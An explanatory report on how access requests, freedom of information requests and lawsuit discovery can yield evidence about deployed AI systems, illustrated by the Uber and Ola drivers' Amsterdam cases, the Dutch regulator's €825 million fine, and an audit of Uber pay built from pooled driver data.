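# Legal access requests as a way to examine deployed AI systems

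## Three legal routes to evidence about an AI system

Organisations that run AI systems keep records of what those systems do, and outsiders can sometimes use the law to obtain them. Data protection law lets people ask for a copy of the information an organisation holds about them. Freedom of information law lets people request records from public bodies. In a lawsuit, each side can compel the other to produce evidence. Legislators did not design any of these routes for auditing AI, but they offer an alternative to relying on an organisation's voluntary cooperation. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study of outside audits of algorithms, notes that organisations mostly grant auditors data on the organisations' own terms.

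The reach of each route matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies hold nearly all the records about these models, and freedom of information law does not bind those companies directly.

### Access requests

In an access request, a person uses Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or its UK version, to demand a copy of their personal data and information about its use. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, such as a home address, a fraud score or a chat history. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company based outside the EU must also answer if it offers goods or services to people there, as American AI developers do.

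People can make a subject access request out loud or in a social media message, and a friend or solicitor can make it for them, according to *A guide to subject access* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator. Under the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), the controller must answer within one month, or three if the request is complex, and must supply the first copy free. In the UK, this time limit is paused while the controller waits for the requester to clarify what they want.

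The requester can also ask what the data are for, who has received them, how long the controller will keep them and where they came from. In *7+1 tips on how to make the most out of your DSAR*, the campaign group Privacy International recommended in 2020 asking for all of this, because raw data can be hard to interpret alone. According to Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a "copy" of the data includes whole documents or database extracts when the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively.

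The most useful part of Article 15 for AI is paragraph 1(h), which obliges the controller to disclose any automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. The paragraph refers to Article 22, which restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. A controller may make such decisions only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

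This link to Article 22 is a weak point for requesters. A controller that can show that an employee genuinely weighed the machine's output can argue that it made no automated decision and doesn't have to explain the logic. The paragraph requires the explanation "at least in those cases", so a requester can argue that it applies more widely, but can't count on that. The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which also depend on whether there was meaningful human involvement. Anyone deciding that must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much explanation is enough in *Case C-203/22* (2025), which concerned a credit score.

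Several limits apply even to a valid request:

- The copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others. The GDPR's preamble, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-487/21* (2023) quotes, counts trade secrets and the copyright in software among those rights. The preamble also warns controllers against using this as a reason to hand over nothing.
- A controller that cannot tell whose data a record contains need not answer, unless the requester supplies details that identify them. This can matter after de-identification, the removal or masking of details that could reveal whose data a record contains.
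- National laws may cut the right back for purposes such as security, defence and criminal investigation.
- In the UK, a requester gets only what a "reasonable and proportionate search" turns up, under the amended Article 15 in *Rights of the data subject*.

A controller may also refuse a request, or charge for it, if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man signed up for an optician's newsletter, sent an access request thirteen days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The Court ruled that even a first request can be excessive if the controller proves that the person made it to manufacture a claim for compensation and not to check how the company used the data. The European Commission had proposed adding a similar ground to the GDPR in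 November 2025. Researchers who use access requests to study a system have some reason to watch how courts apply the ruling, though their requests are quite different from the abuse the Court described.

After a refusal, the person can complain to the data protection regulator, go to court, or both. They can ask a non-profit to act for them, and they can claim compensation for damage they prove.

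### Freedom of information requests

A freedom of information request asks a public body for records it holds. Anyone may make one without giving a reason, though the EU's own institutions are a partial exception. The body must release the records unless a legal exemption allows it to withhold them. A private AI developer does not have to answer such a request. However, according to the nibusinessinfo guide *The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act*, a request to a public body can cover information that a business holds on that body's behalf, for example under a contract.

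In the UK the requester writes to the authority, which has 20 working days to reply, or up to 40 when it needs to weigh the public interest. Most authorities charge nothing, but they can refuse if the work would cost too much. The limit is £600 for central government and £450 for other bodies, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Health. At the official rate of £25 an hour, that allows 24 or 18 hours of searching, which a broad request for emails about an algorithm can easily use up. If the authority refuses, the requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the ICO, as the ICO's *How to access information from a public authority* (2026) explains. A tribunal hears appeals after that.

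The American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers the executive branch of the federal government; each state has its own law for state and local bodies. According to George Washington University's *What is the FOIA*, records are presumed open unless one of nine exemptions applies, people of any nationality can request them, and fees vary by requester. Agencies have 20 working days to respond, plus ten in unusual circumstances, but Criminal Legal News' *Quick and Dirty FOIA Guide* remarks that they almost never meet the deadline. The law firm FOIAdvocates explains that a requester can sue in federal court as soon as a response is overdue, but must first appeal within the agency if it refuses the request on time.

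Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in a member state, a right of access to documents of EU institutions such as the Commission. National and city governments in Europe follow national laws. An EU institution has 15 working days to answer a request and can extend that once by another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and after a second refusal can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

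All three systems protect personal data and security, so public bodies usually remove names and individual case files before release, and may withhold records of policing or defence systems entirely. The systems differ more over commercial secrets, the exemption an AI software supplier is most likely to invoke. In Britain, section 43 of the Act covers trade secrets and, according to Open Rights Group's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, information whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. The authority must still release the information if the public interest favours release, and the EU regulation has a similar override. The American exemption for confidential business information has no such override, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision (*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*) a company need not show that release would cause it substantial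 competitive harm. Only the UK sets a fixed cost ceiling. American agencies charge some requesters for search and copying, and an EU institution facing a very large request may try to agree a narrower one with the applicant.

### Discovery in a lawsuit

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence. It covers much more than the other routes but is much harder to start, because only a party to a case can use it. That requires a legal claim, and usually lawyers and money. Rules 26 to 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in American federal courts. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces them.

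Under Rule 34, a party can ask the other side to produce documents and electronic data, or to let it "inspect, copy, test, or sample" them. The other side has 30 days to agree or to object with specific reasons. The request must describe what it seeks with reasonable particularity, which is hard for an outsider who doesn't yet know what logs a company keeps. To learn some of this, a party can send the other up to 25 written questions, which the other must answer under oath, and can question witnesses in person, normally for up to seven hours each.

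Rule 30(b)(6) lets a party question a company itself rather than an individual employee. The party lists its topics, and the company must send someone to testify about everything known or reasonably available to it on those topics. The company can't avoid a question about how its safety filter worked in March by sending an engineer who doesn't know, because it has to find out and prepare a witness who can answer.

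The main limit is proportionality, which a judge assesses by considering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the cost and intrusion of producing it outweigh the benefit. Unequal access tends to favour people suing an AI developer, since the developer has nearly all the relevant data. Confidential communications with lawyers, and documents that a party or its advisers prepared for the litigation, are largely protected from disclosure even when relevant. Those documents could include tests of a model that a company's lawyers commissioned after someone threatened to sue.

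A company can't always withhold evidence from a lawsuit because it contains trade secrets. A judge who accepts that the evidence is sensitive will often issue a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it. For instance, the order can restrict source code to named experts. Claimants can therefore obtain material that no company would publish, but the public may learn little from it, because the claimant's experts can be barred from telling anyone outside the case what they learned about the system's behaviour.

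If a party refuses to produce evidence, its opponent must first try to resolve the dispute over it and can then ask the judge to order production. If the party disobeys that order, the judge may treat disputed facts as proved, bar a defence, decide the whole case against the party or hold it in contempt. The rules on lost data are milder. A party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects litigation, but the judge may presume that missing records were damaging to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion of old chat logs would rarely meet that standard unless it continued after the duty to preserve had begun.

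English lawyers call this stage disclosure, and it is narrower. Under a standard order, each party searches for the documents it relies on and those that help or harm either side's case. Parties do not ordinarily question a company's representative under oath before trial, so there is no exact equivalent of Rule 30(b)(6). Witnesses instead give written statements and face cross-examination in court. The recipient of a document may use it only for that case until it comes up at a public hearing, and this restriction applies without a special order. The loser generally pays much of the winner's legal costs, which is a serious deterrent for an individual suing a large company.

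### The evidence an AI system can leave

The narrowest kind of evidence is the file on one person, which contains the inputs a system used about them and the score or decision it produced. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the output log, a stored record of a user's prompt and the model's reply. Logs from many users can show patterns that no single user could see. They can reveal regurgitation, for example, where a model reproduces text from its training data word for word or nearly so. To establish regurgitation, an investigator has to rule out retrieval, where the system draws on text outside the model by fetching documents while it answers a prompt. A log that omits the fetched documents may not be enough to rule it out.

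Besides its outputs, the evidence about an AI system includes its training data, program code and model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers also run internal evaluations, which are tests of a model's behaviour or abilities that they need not publish. Staff messages can show what people at the company knew about a problem and when, and testimony can supply facts that no document records.

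The table applies the rules above to each kind. The entries describe what a requester can hope for when the request goes well.

| Evidence | Access request | Freedom of information request | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's inputs and scores | Yes, the requester's own | Rarely, because of the personal data exemption | Yes, if relevant |
| Output logs from many users | Only the requester's own entries | Only logs that a public body holds, with personal data removed | Yes, probably as a de-identified sample |
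| Training data | Only data about the requester that the controller can find | If a public body holds them and no exemption applies | Yes, often on restricted terms |
| Code and model weights | No; at most an explanation of the logic | If a public body holds them and the supplier's secrecy claim fails | Possible under a protective order |
| Internal evaluations | Only parts about the requester | Those that a public body ran or received | Yes, except tests prepared for the lawsuit |
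| Staff messages | Only parts about the requester | Public bodies' messages, with exempt parts removed | Yes, except confidential legal advice |
| Testimony | No | No | Yes; in England mainly at trial |

### Records and tests

Nearly everything in the table is a record of past events. In a test, the investigator chooses the input. Suppose a lender's model turns down an applicant, and she obtains her inputs and score. She can check whether the lender had her income right, but she can't tell whether a different postcode would have changed the result unless somebody runs the model again with only that field changed.

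Records from many people can partly answer such questions, but their quality matters a great deal. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor had to estimate whether outcomes differed between demographic groups, which is one of the simplest tasks in the field. The auditor was given summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Stripping down or anonymising the individual records could sharply increase the auditor's errors. So the de-identification that makes an organisation or a judge willing to release data can also make the data unsuitable for an audit. Zaccour and colleagues add that an organisation could release poor data and take credit for openness while real disparities stay hidden.

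Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. If a chatbot does something harmful in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A random sample of 300 with no examples therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. One user's history is not a random sample, because that user may never have raised the subject that triggers the behaviour. A tester can ask about that subject directly and repeat the question a thousand times.

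Whether the law can force a company to allow testing of its system depends on the route. An access request yields existing data and an explanation. American agencies need not create new records to answer a request, though an agency that releases a working model gives the requester the means to test it. Rule 34 mentions testing and sampling, so it gives a litigant the best argument for running a company's system under controlled conditions. The amount of testing allowed would depend on proportionality. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot without a legal request, but only the version available that day. By the time a dispute begins, the developer may have replaced the model or changed its instructions, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

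Tests show what a system can do under arranged conditions, but a claimant often has to prove what it did to a particular person. The original log is better evidence of that than any number of new tests. Internal evaluations fall between logs and new tests. They are records of tests, but the developer chose the questions, and an outsider who obtains the results cannot ask different ones.

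## Uber and Ola: drivers demand their scores and the reasons for dismissal

In 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used access requests to find out how software was rating, paying and, in some cases, dismissing them. Nearly all worked in the UK, and one worked in Portugal. They were backed by the British App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain and pool their data. When the companies' answers fell short, the drivers sued in Amsterdam, because both companies control their European driver data from the Netherlands.

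None of the software was a frontier model, but Article 22 applies to simple and advanced systems alike, so someone dismissed by a language model could make the same arguments.

### What the drivers asked for

Two drivers wrote to Ola on 23 June 2020 and a third on 5 August, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers*. They asked for their data as a CSV file, a plain table that a spreadsheet can open. Ola sent some digital files and copies of documents. The drivers then pointed to Ola's privacy statement and accompanying documents, which listed many categories of data they had not received. Other requesters can also compare what they receive with the company's privacy notice, one of the few places where an outsider can learn what records a company keeps.

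The drivers particularly wanted the data behind their "fraud probability score" and the earnings profile that influenced which jobs Ola offered them. They also asked how Ola allocated journeys and made automated decisions. Ola's system had made deductions from one driver's earnings. Another dispute concerned Guardian, a machine-learning system that monitors trips for what Ola calls irregular activity.

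Uber's drivers asked for data on their trips and the rating each passenger had given them. Uber had shown them only an average over their last 500 trips. The drivers also asked about "batched matching", the system that pairs drivers with passengers, and "upfront pricing", which fixes a price before the trip begins. Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud wanted the evidence against them. Uber answered with a PDF that described the data in general terms, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the later appeal rulings.

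The drivers openly said they also wanted the data to calculate the minimum wage they were owed, bargain collectively and gather evidence for disputes over their employment status. Ola argued that this was an abuse of data protection rights. The District Court disagreed, holding that a person need not give a reason for an access request and that the company must prove abuse. The drivers did want to check whether their data were accurate and lawfully used, which sets them apart from the newsletter subscriber in Case C-526/24.

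### What the courts granted

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases on 11 March 2021. Ten Uber drivers and three Ola drivers had sued over their access requests, and four Uber drivers had sued over their dismissals. The drivers' union, ADCU, announced the results in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. The law firm BDK Advokati, in *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*, read the Uber access ruling as mostly a win for the company. The drivers had won some specific items but lost most of their broader demands. They appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023.

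| What the drivers wanted | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All the personal data held on them | Ola: no, too general. Uber: mostly no | Yes: both companies had wrongly rejected the requests |
| Uber's rating for each trip | Yes, without identifying passengers | Uber must also explain how it determines average ratings |
| Exact start and end points of Uber trips | No: Uber may blur them to protect passengers | No reported change |
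| How Uber matches drivers with passengers | No: not an automated decision under Article 22 | Yes |
| How Uber sets upfront prices | No | Yes |
| Data behind Uber's fraud dismissals | Yes, for two drivers | Yes, and Uber must explain the decisions |
| Ola's fraud probability score and earnings profile | Yes, the data used to create them | Yes, including information about the score and profile themselves |
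| How Ola allocates journeys | No | Yes |
| Ola's automatic deductions from earnings | Yes: Ola must explain the logic | No reported change |
| Data that Ola's Guardian system used | Yes | No reported change |
| Data in a machine-readable format | Ola: no need to change the format | Yes: a PDF is not enough |

The ADCU also said the 2021 rulings would open Uber's identity-checking system, Real Time ID, to scrutiny. But its more detailed account describes an order about Guardian only, so the claim about Real Time ID is doubtful.

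Many of the refusals in 2021 had little to do with secrecy. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the District Court considered the request for all of Ola's data too general. According to the ADCU, the court also expected drivers to show that they had been subject to an automated decision before they could demand an explanation of one. This is difficult for drivers who are asking because they don't know how the company made its decision. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023), a scholarly chapter on the 2021 judgments, found barriers to using these rights effectively and argued that the appeal should correct several of the court's views.

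The Court of Appeal required more of the companies. The information they gave a driver had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), described the result as a right to meaningful information about the logic of matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing. But Lomas (2023) observed in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that workers still struggled to see enough of a platform's data processing to know what to ask for.

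### Human review

Uber's main defence in the dismissal case was that people had made the decisions. Software flagged possible fraud, but Uber dismissed a driver only after two employees on its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The District Court accepted that account. Uber therefore did not have to explain the dismissals as automated decisions, although it had to show two of the drivers the data it had relied on.

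Ola did worse over its deductions. Its system classified certain journeys as invalid and imposed penalties for them, and Ola's own description of the process mentioned no human intervention beforehand. The court concluded that the decision was automated, and it required Ola to explain the logic (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The evidence came from what Ola told the court during the lawsuit; the original access requests had not produced it.

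The Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument about its reviewers, finding on the facts that their reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In the companion Ola case, WageIndicator summarised the test as whether human oversight is meaningful and not just a token act. An outsider would find it hard to check this from one driver's file, which may record that two people approved a dismissal without showing what either of them considered.

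The same District Court had also ordered Uber to reinstate drivers dismissed by an algorithm, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. The court gave that default judgment without hearing Uber's side, so it is weak evidence of how Uber's system worked.

### Trade secrets and security

The companies argued that disclosing information about fraud allegations would expose trade secrets and undermine their platforms' security. The security argument has some force, because a driver who knows exactly which pattern of trips triggers a fraud alert can avoid that pattern and keep cheating.

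The 2021 rulings allowed some disclosure despite these concerns. The District Court ordered Ola to give drivers the personal data it had used to profile them and to tell them which segments it had placed them in, so that they could check the classification. A driver could use this to find a wrong entry, but might not learn how much each entry affected the score.

The Court of Appeal went further and rejected both arguments, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (the title is wrong, since these cases were about data). According to Eurofound's record, a company cannot rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. That is a strong rule for requesters, but the drivers did not win a right to inspect source code or run the fraud model on invented trips. The EU's Court of Justice later considered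 how to handle trade secrets in a dispute over a credit score.

Uber had more success when it objected on grounds of passenger privacy. The District Court let it blur where trips began and ended, and Worker Info Exchange worried that this would stop drivers from checking the basis of their fares or comparing earnings with costs. Drivers and researchers have still combined the data Uber releases to study pay statistically.

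### The penalties and what the drivers received

The Court of Appeal gave Uber one month to comply with the access ruling and set a penalty for failing to do so. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to Eurofound, the case concerned the automated dismissal of two drivers, one in the UK and one in Portugal.

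The documented disclosures by Uber and Ola were limited. Ola had supplied its first set of files before the lawsuit, and Uber had supplied some digital files, average ratings and general descriptions of data. The courts then ordered both companies to provide much more. Eurofound's record ends with Uber still in breach, and does not establish whether Uber paid the penalties or whether the two dismissed drivers ever received an adequate explanation. The rulings are good evidence of what drivers were entitled to know, but they do not make public how Uber's fraud detection works, or even one driver's complete fraud file.

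Worker Info Exchange's international foundation has since moved from demanding data to demanding compensation. In September 2026 it filed a collective action in Amsterdam over Uber's dynamic pay and work allocation, on behalf of drivers in the UK and six EU countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*).

### The €825 million fine

The largest sanction against Uber over its automated decisions came from a separate dispute in France. Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019 and repeatedly asked the company for all the data it held on him. He told the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, that Uber either refused or complied only in part. Uber disconnected him after he helped organise protests, and he suspected that an algorithm had made the decision. PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association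 that helps people retrieve their data, then worked with him and other French drivers.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took up the drivers' case. It complained to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, in 2020 and supplemented the complaint in 2021, according to the regulator's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch Data Protection Authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000.

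The complaints came from 171 French drivers, and the case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published these findings in an October summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

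The published findings do not cover permanent deactivation for fraud, which was the central issue in the Amsterdam dismissal case. Uber told Reuters that it had never permanently deactivated an account over suspected fraud without human review, and that the temporary suspensions were usually brief. The fine does not contradict the first claim, but the 2023 appeal ruling casts doubt on the value of such reviews, at least for the drivers in that case.

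Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that its policies included human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, and said that low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, instead reported Uber's position as being that it no longer deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did.

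Access requests helped start this case, but no published account shows that data obtained through them was used as evidence for the fine. Reuters reported that the drivers' search for data eventually led to the investigation. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, attributes the discovery of automated deactivation to research that the association began. The association has an interest in that account, and the release does not identify which records showed that deactivation was automated.

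The complaint relied partly on messages that drivers had received without requesting them. *Uber : 825 millions d’euros d’amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs* (Clavey, 2026) reports that the complaint accused Uber of banning drivers after sending identical automatic messages. Identical messages suggest automation but can't prove it, because a human reviewer can also send a standard letter. The regulators had to establish whether anyone had reviewed the decisions. The French regulator refers to checks and an analysis of the evidence they obtained, but the regulator doesn't say whether that evidence included any driver's access file.

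The Dutch authority had already fined Uber a much smaller sum, €10 million, in December 2023, in a case that arose from the same French complaint. That fine was partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to access their data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. A failed access request can therefore be useful evidence of a breach of the right of access, even when it reveals nothing about the algorithm.

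### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831), which requires platforms to give the people who work through them some of this information without being asked. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Its rules on algorithmic management cover self-employed people as well as employees, so a driver does not first have to prove that they are an employee.

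A platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which automated systems it uses to monitor them and make decisions about them. It must also state the types of data used, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers can ask for a fuller version, and their representatives receive comprehensive information. Under these rules, the Amsterdam drivers would have had a basic description of matching and pay from the start and could have used it to make a more precise request.

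The change is greatest for dismissals. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must receive a reply within two weeks. Workers are also entitled to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or *supported*. Uber's argument about its two reviewers would not defeat that right, because the software would have supported the decision even if the reviewers had done their job properly.

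This protection may become more important if the GDPR changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

Drivers will still need to ask for their own records. The general notice doesn't contain a person's trip history, and a statement of reasons may omit the data needed to check it. The directive gives workers a right to take their data with them, including ratings, and requires platforms to provide free tools for this, but workers still have to use that right. That right also doesn't let an individual driver test the system or compare its treatment of thousands of others. A platform could describe the main parameters accurately while its software made mistakes that are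 visible only in the combined data.

Workers generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law, so drivers in a country that missed the deadline may have to keep using the GDPR. The directive does not bind the UK, where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked.

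## Uber pay: researchers combine drivers' access requests

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined the files of 258 UK drivers to try to find out whether most drivers earn less since Uber changed its software, and whether Uber now keeps more of the typical fare. A single driver's file can't show this because it covers pay for only that driver's trips. The combined files cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers, based at the University of Oxford, believe this is the first large audit of an algorithm to rely on access requests, apart from OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that examined a German credit score.

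The researchers were interested in Uber's switch to dynamic pricing. Uber used to take a fixed percentage of each fare, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers could work out its share. In February 2023 it began calculating the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip in London, and by that summer it was doing so across the UK. The calculation depends on the place, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid and banned drivers from asking them. Around the start of 2025 it began telling drivers its average share for the week, but still not its share of each trip.

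### How the researchers built the dataset

Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit behind the Amsterdam cases, recruited the drivers. Each signed an affidavit letting the organisation request and receive their data for advocacy and research, and 258 volunteered their files for the study. The researchers used responses that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024, after the Amsterdam appeal court had ordered Uber to give drivers fuller, machine-readable data.

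A typical response contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them CSV tables from different parts of Uber's systems. The tables listed trips, with times and distances, and the payments and charges on the driver's account. They also included incomplete data on what passengers had paid. To work out what each field meant, the researchers read Uber's guide to the files, compared the figures with drivers' weekly earnings reports, and checked their interpretation with drivers and organisers.

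They then wrote a program to clean and join the tables. It ran in Worker Info Exchange's office, on a dedicated laptop that only one senior staff member could use. Before the larger dataset went to Oxford, the program removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code that the researchers could not trace back.

Joining the tables was difficult because Uber had supplied no trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by timestamp. A more serious problem was that the "original fare" field changed meaning. It held the price the passenger paid until February 2022, then something else for a year. The commission charges also disappeared from the payments table, at about the time Uber changed its payment arrangements after losing a UK Supreme Court case. Drivers and passengers confirmed that the field returned to its old meaning in February 2023. Without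 people who could check the figures against real journeys, the researchers might have used a year of wrong fares. They still have no data on Uber's share for the year immediately before dynamic pricing.

Drivers also influenced what the study measured. Fifteen attended a session where they looked at early graphs and said what they wanted to know. Several complained about time spent waiting for jobs, and some suspected that the software penalized them for turning trips down.

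### Uber's share of a fare

The company's share, or take rate, is the part of the passenger's fare that does not go to the driver:

take rate = (fare − driver's pay) ÷ fare

If a passenger pays £20 and the driver receives £15, Uber's take rate is (20 − 15) ÷ 20, or 25%. One driver at the session had asked a passenger what she paid. She said £64, and he had received £32, so the take rate was 50%.

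Since dynamic pricing began, Uber's share of the fare has varied widely between trips. It is often 40% to 50% and sometimes higher, but on other trips Uber pays the driver more than the passenger paid. The mean share is still 25%, but the median per driver has risen to 29%, and only 46% of drivers still keep an average of 75% or more of the fare.

Uber's mean share per trip can stay stable while its share of all the money passengers pay rises sharply, because Uber tends to take a bigger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes two trips. On the first, the passenger pays £10 and the driver receives all of it. On the second, the passenger pays £40 and the driver receives £20. Uber's shares are 0% and 50%, so the mean is 25%. But Uber has kept £20 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 40%. A fixed 25% commission would have given it £12.50.

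This helps to explain the 38% rise that the study found in what Uber keeps from each hour a driver spends on trips, after paying the driver but before its other costs. But the rise can't be attributed entirely to dynamic pricing. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022 and the later one starts in March 2023, so some of the increase may have happened in the year between. The earlier period also includes the pandemic, and Binns and colleagues do not say that they adjusted these amounts for inflation.

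After the BBC reported earlier in 2025 that Uber's share could reach 47%, an Uber spokesman said that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had been stable for many years. The study found that the mean take rate was unchanged, which supports his claim about the average, but a driver who mostly gets trips with a high take rate still receives a smaller share of what passengers pay.

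Uber also calculates its share differently from the researchers, deducting passengers' discounts and third-party fees. If the full price of a trip is £20, the passenger has a £3 discount and the driver receives £14, the researchers count Uber's share as £6, while Uber would count £3. The researchers argue that the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth. But Uber never received the £3 discounted from the fare, so their method gives a higher figure than the amount Uber kept.

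### Hourly pay and waiting time

Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available for a job, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. From 2020 to 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

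| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay including waiting, for 114 drivers who worked throughout both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's median share per driver | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per driver hour on trips | £8.47 (January 2020 to February 2022) | £11.70 (March 2023 to October 2024) |

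The first two rows compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't. Dividing one rate by the other suggests that drivers spent roughly 40% of their working time waiting before the change and 47% after it. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for the next job than driving passengers.

Most of the fall in hourly pay seems to come from extra waiting, which could have causes other than dynamic pricing. Drivers at the session blamed recruitment, and one mentioned 10,000 new drivers on the road. Uber pays nothing for waiting time, so it has little financial reason to limit the number of drivers. That is a reasonable complaint, but it concerns Uber's business rather than its pricing algorithm.

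### Inequality and predictability

Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups' pay was similar before the change, then diverged, and converged somewhat towards the end of 2024. Some of that divergence is inevitable, because the researchers sorted the drivers by whether their pay rose or fell. The 93-to-21 split is stronger evidence that most of these drivers lost out.

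The paper says that pay fell further for these drivers than for the whole sample, but its figures show a fall of £1.45 for them and £3.14 for the whole sample. The two figures may not be comparable, since the paper describes only the second as adjusted for inflation.

The researchers looked for reasons why some drivers did better. Hours worked and years of experience made no clear difference. The drivers whose pay held up or rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This is compatible with the suspicion that Uber's software rewards acceptance, but equally with better-paid drivers having fewer bad offers to reject.

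To measure how predictable pay was, the researchers trained simple statistical models on trips from one year and tested them on trips from another. The models used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance, duration and time of day. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, and the researchers take this as a sign that dynamic pricing made drivers' past experience much less useful. Models trained and tested on trips after the change did well again, and one trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. Drivers might therefore learn the new pattern in time.

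This is the weakest of the main findings. Binns and colleagues describe older data as consistently poor at predicting pay in 2023 and 2024, yet their results include a model trained on 2019 data that scored 0.83 on 2024 data. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, that model should have failed too. Models trained on several years of pooled data mostly scored badly, but their scores were also erratic. A change in Uber's records during 2022 could explain part of this, though the researchers do not say whether the models used the affected fields.

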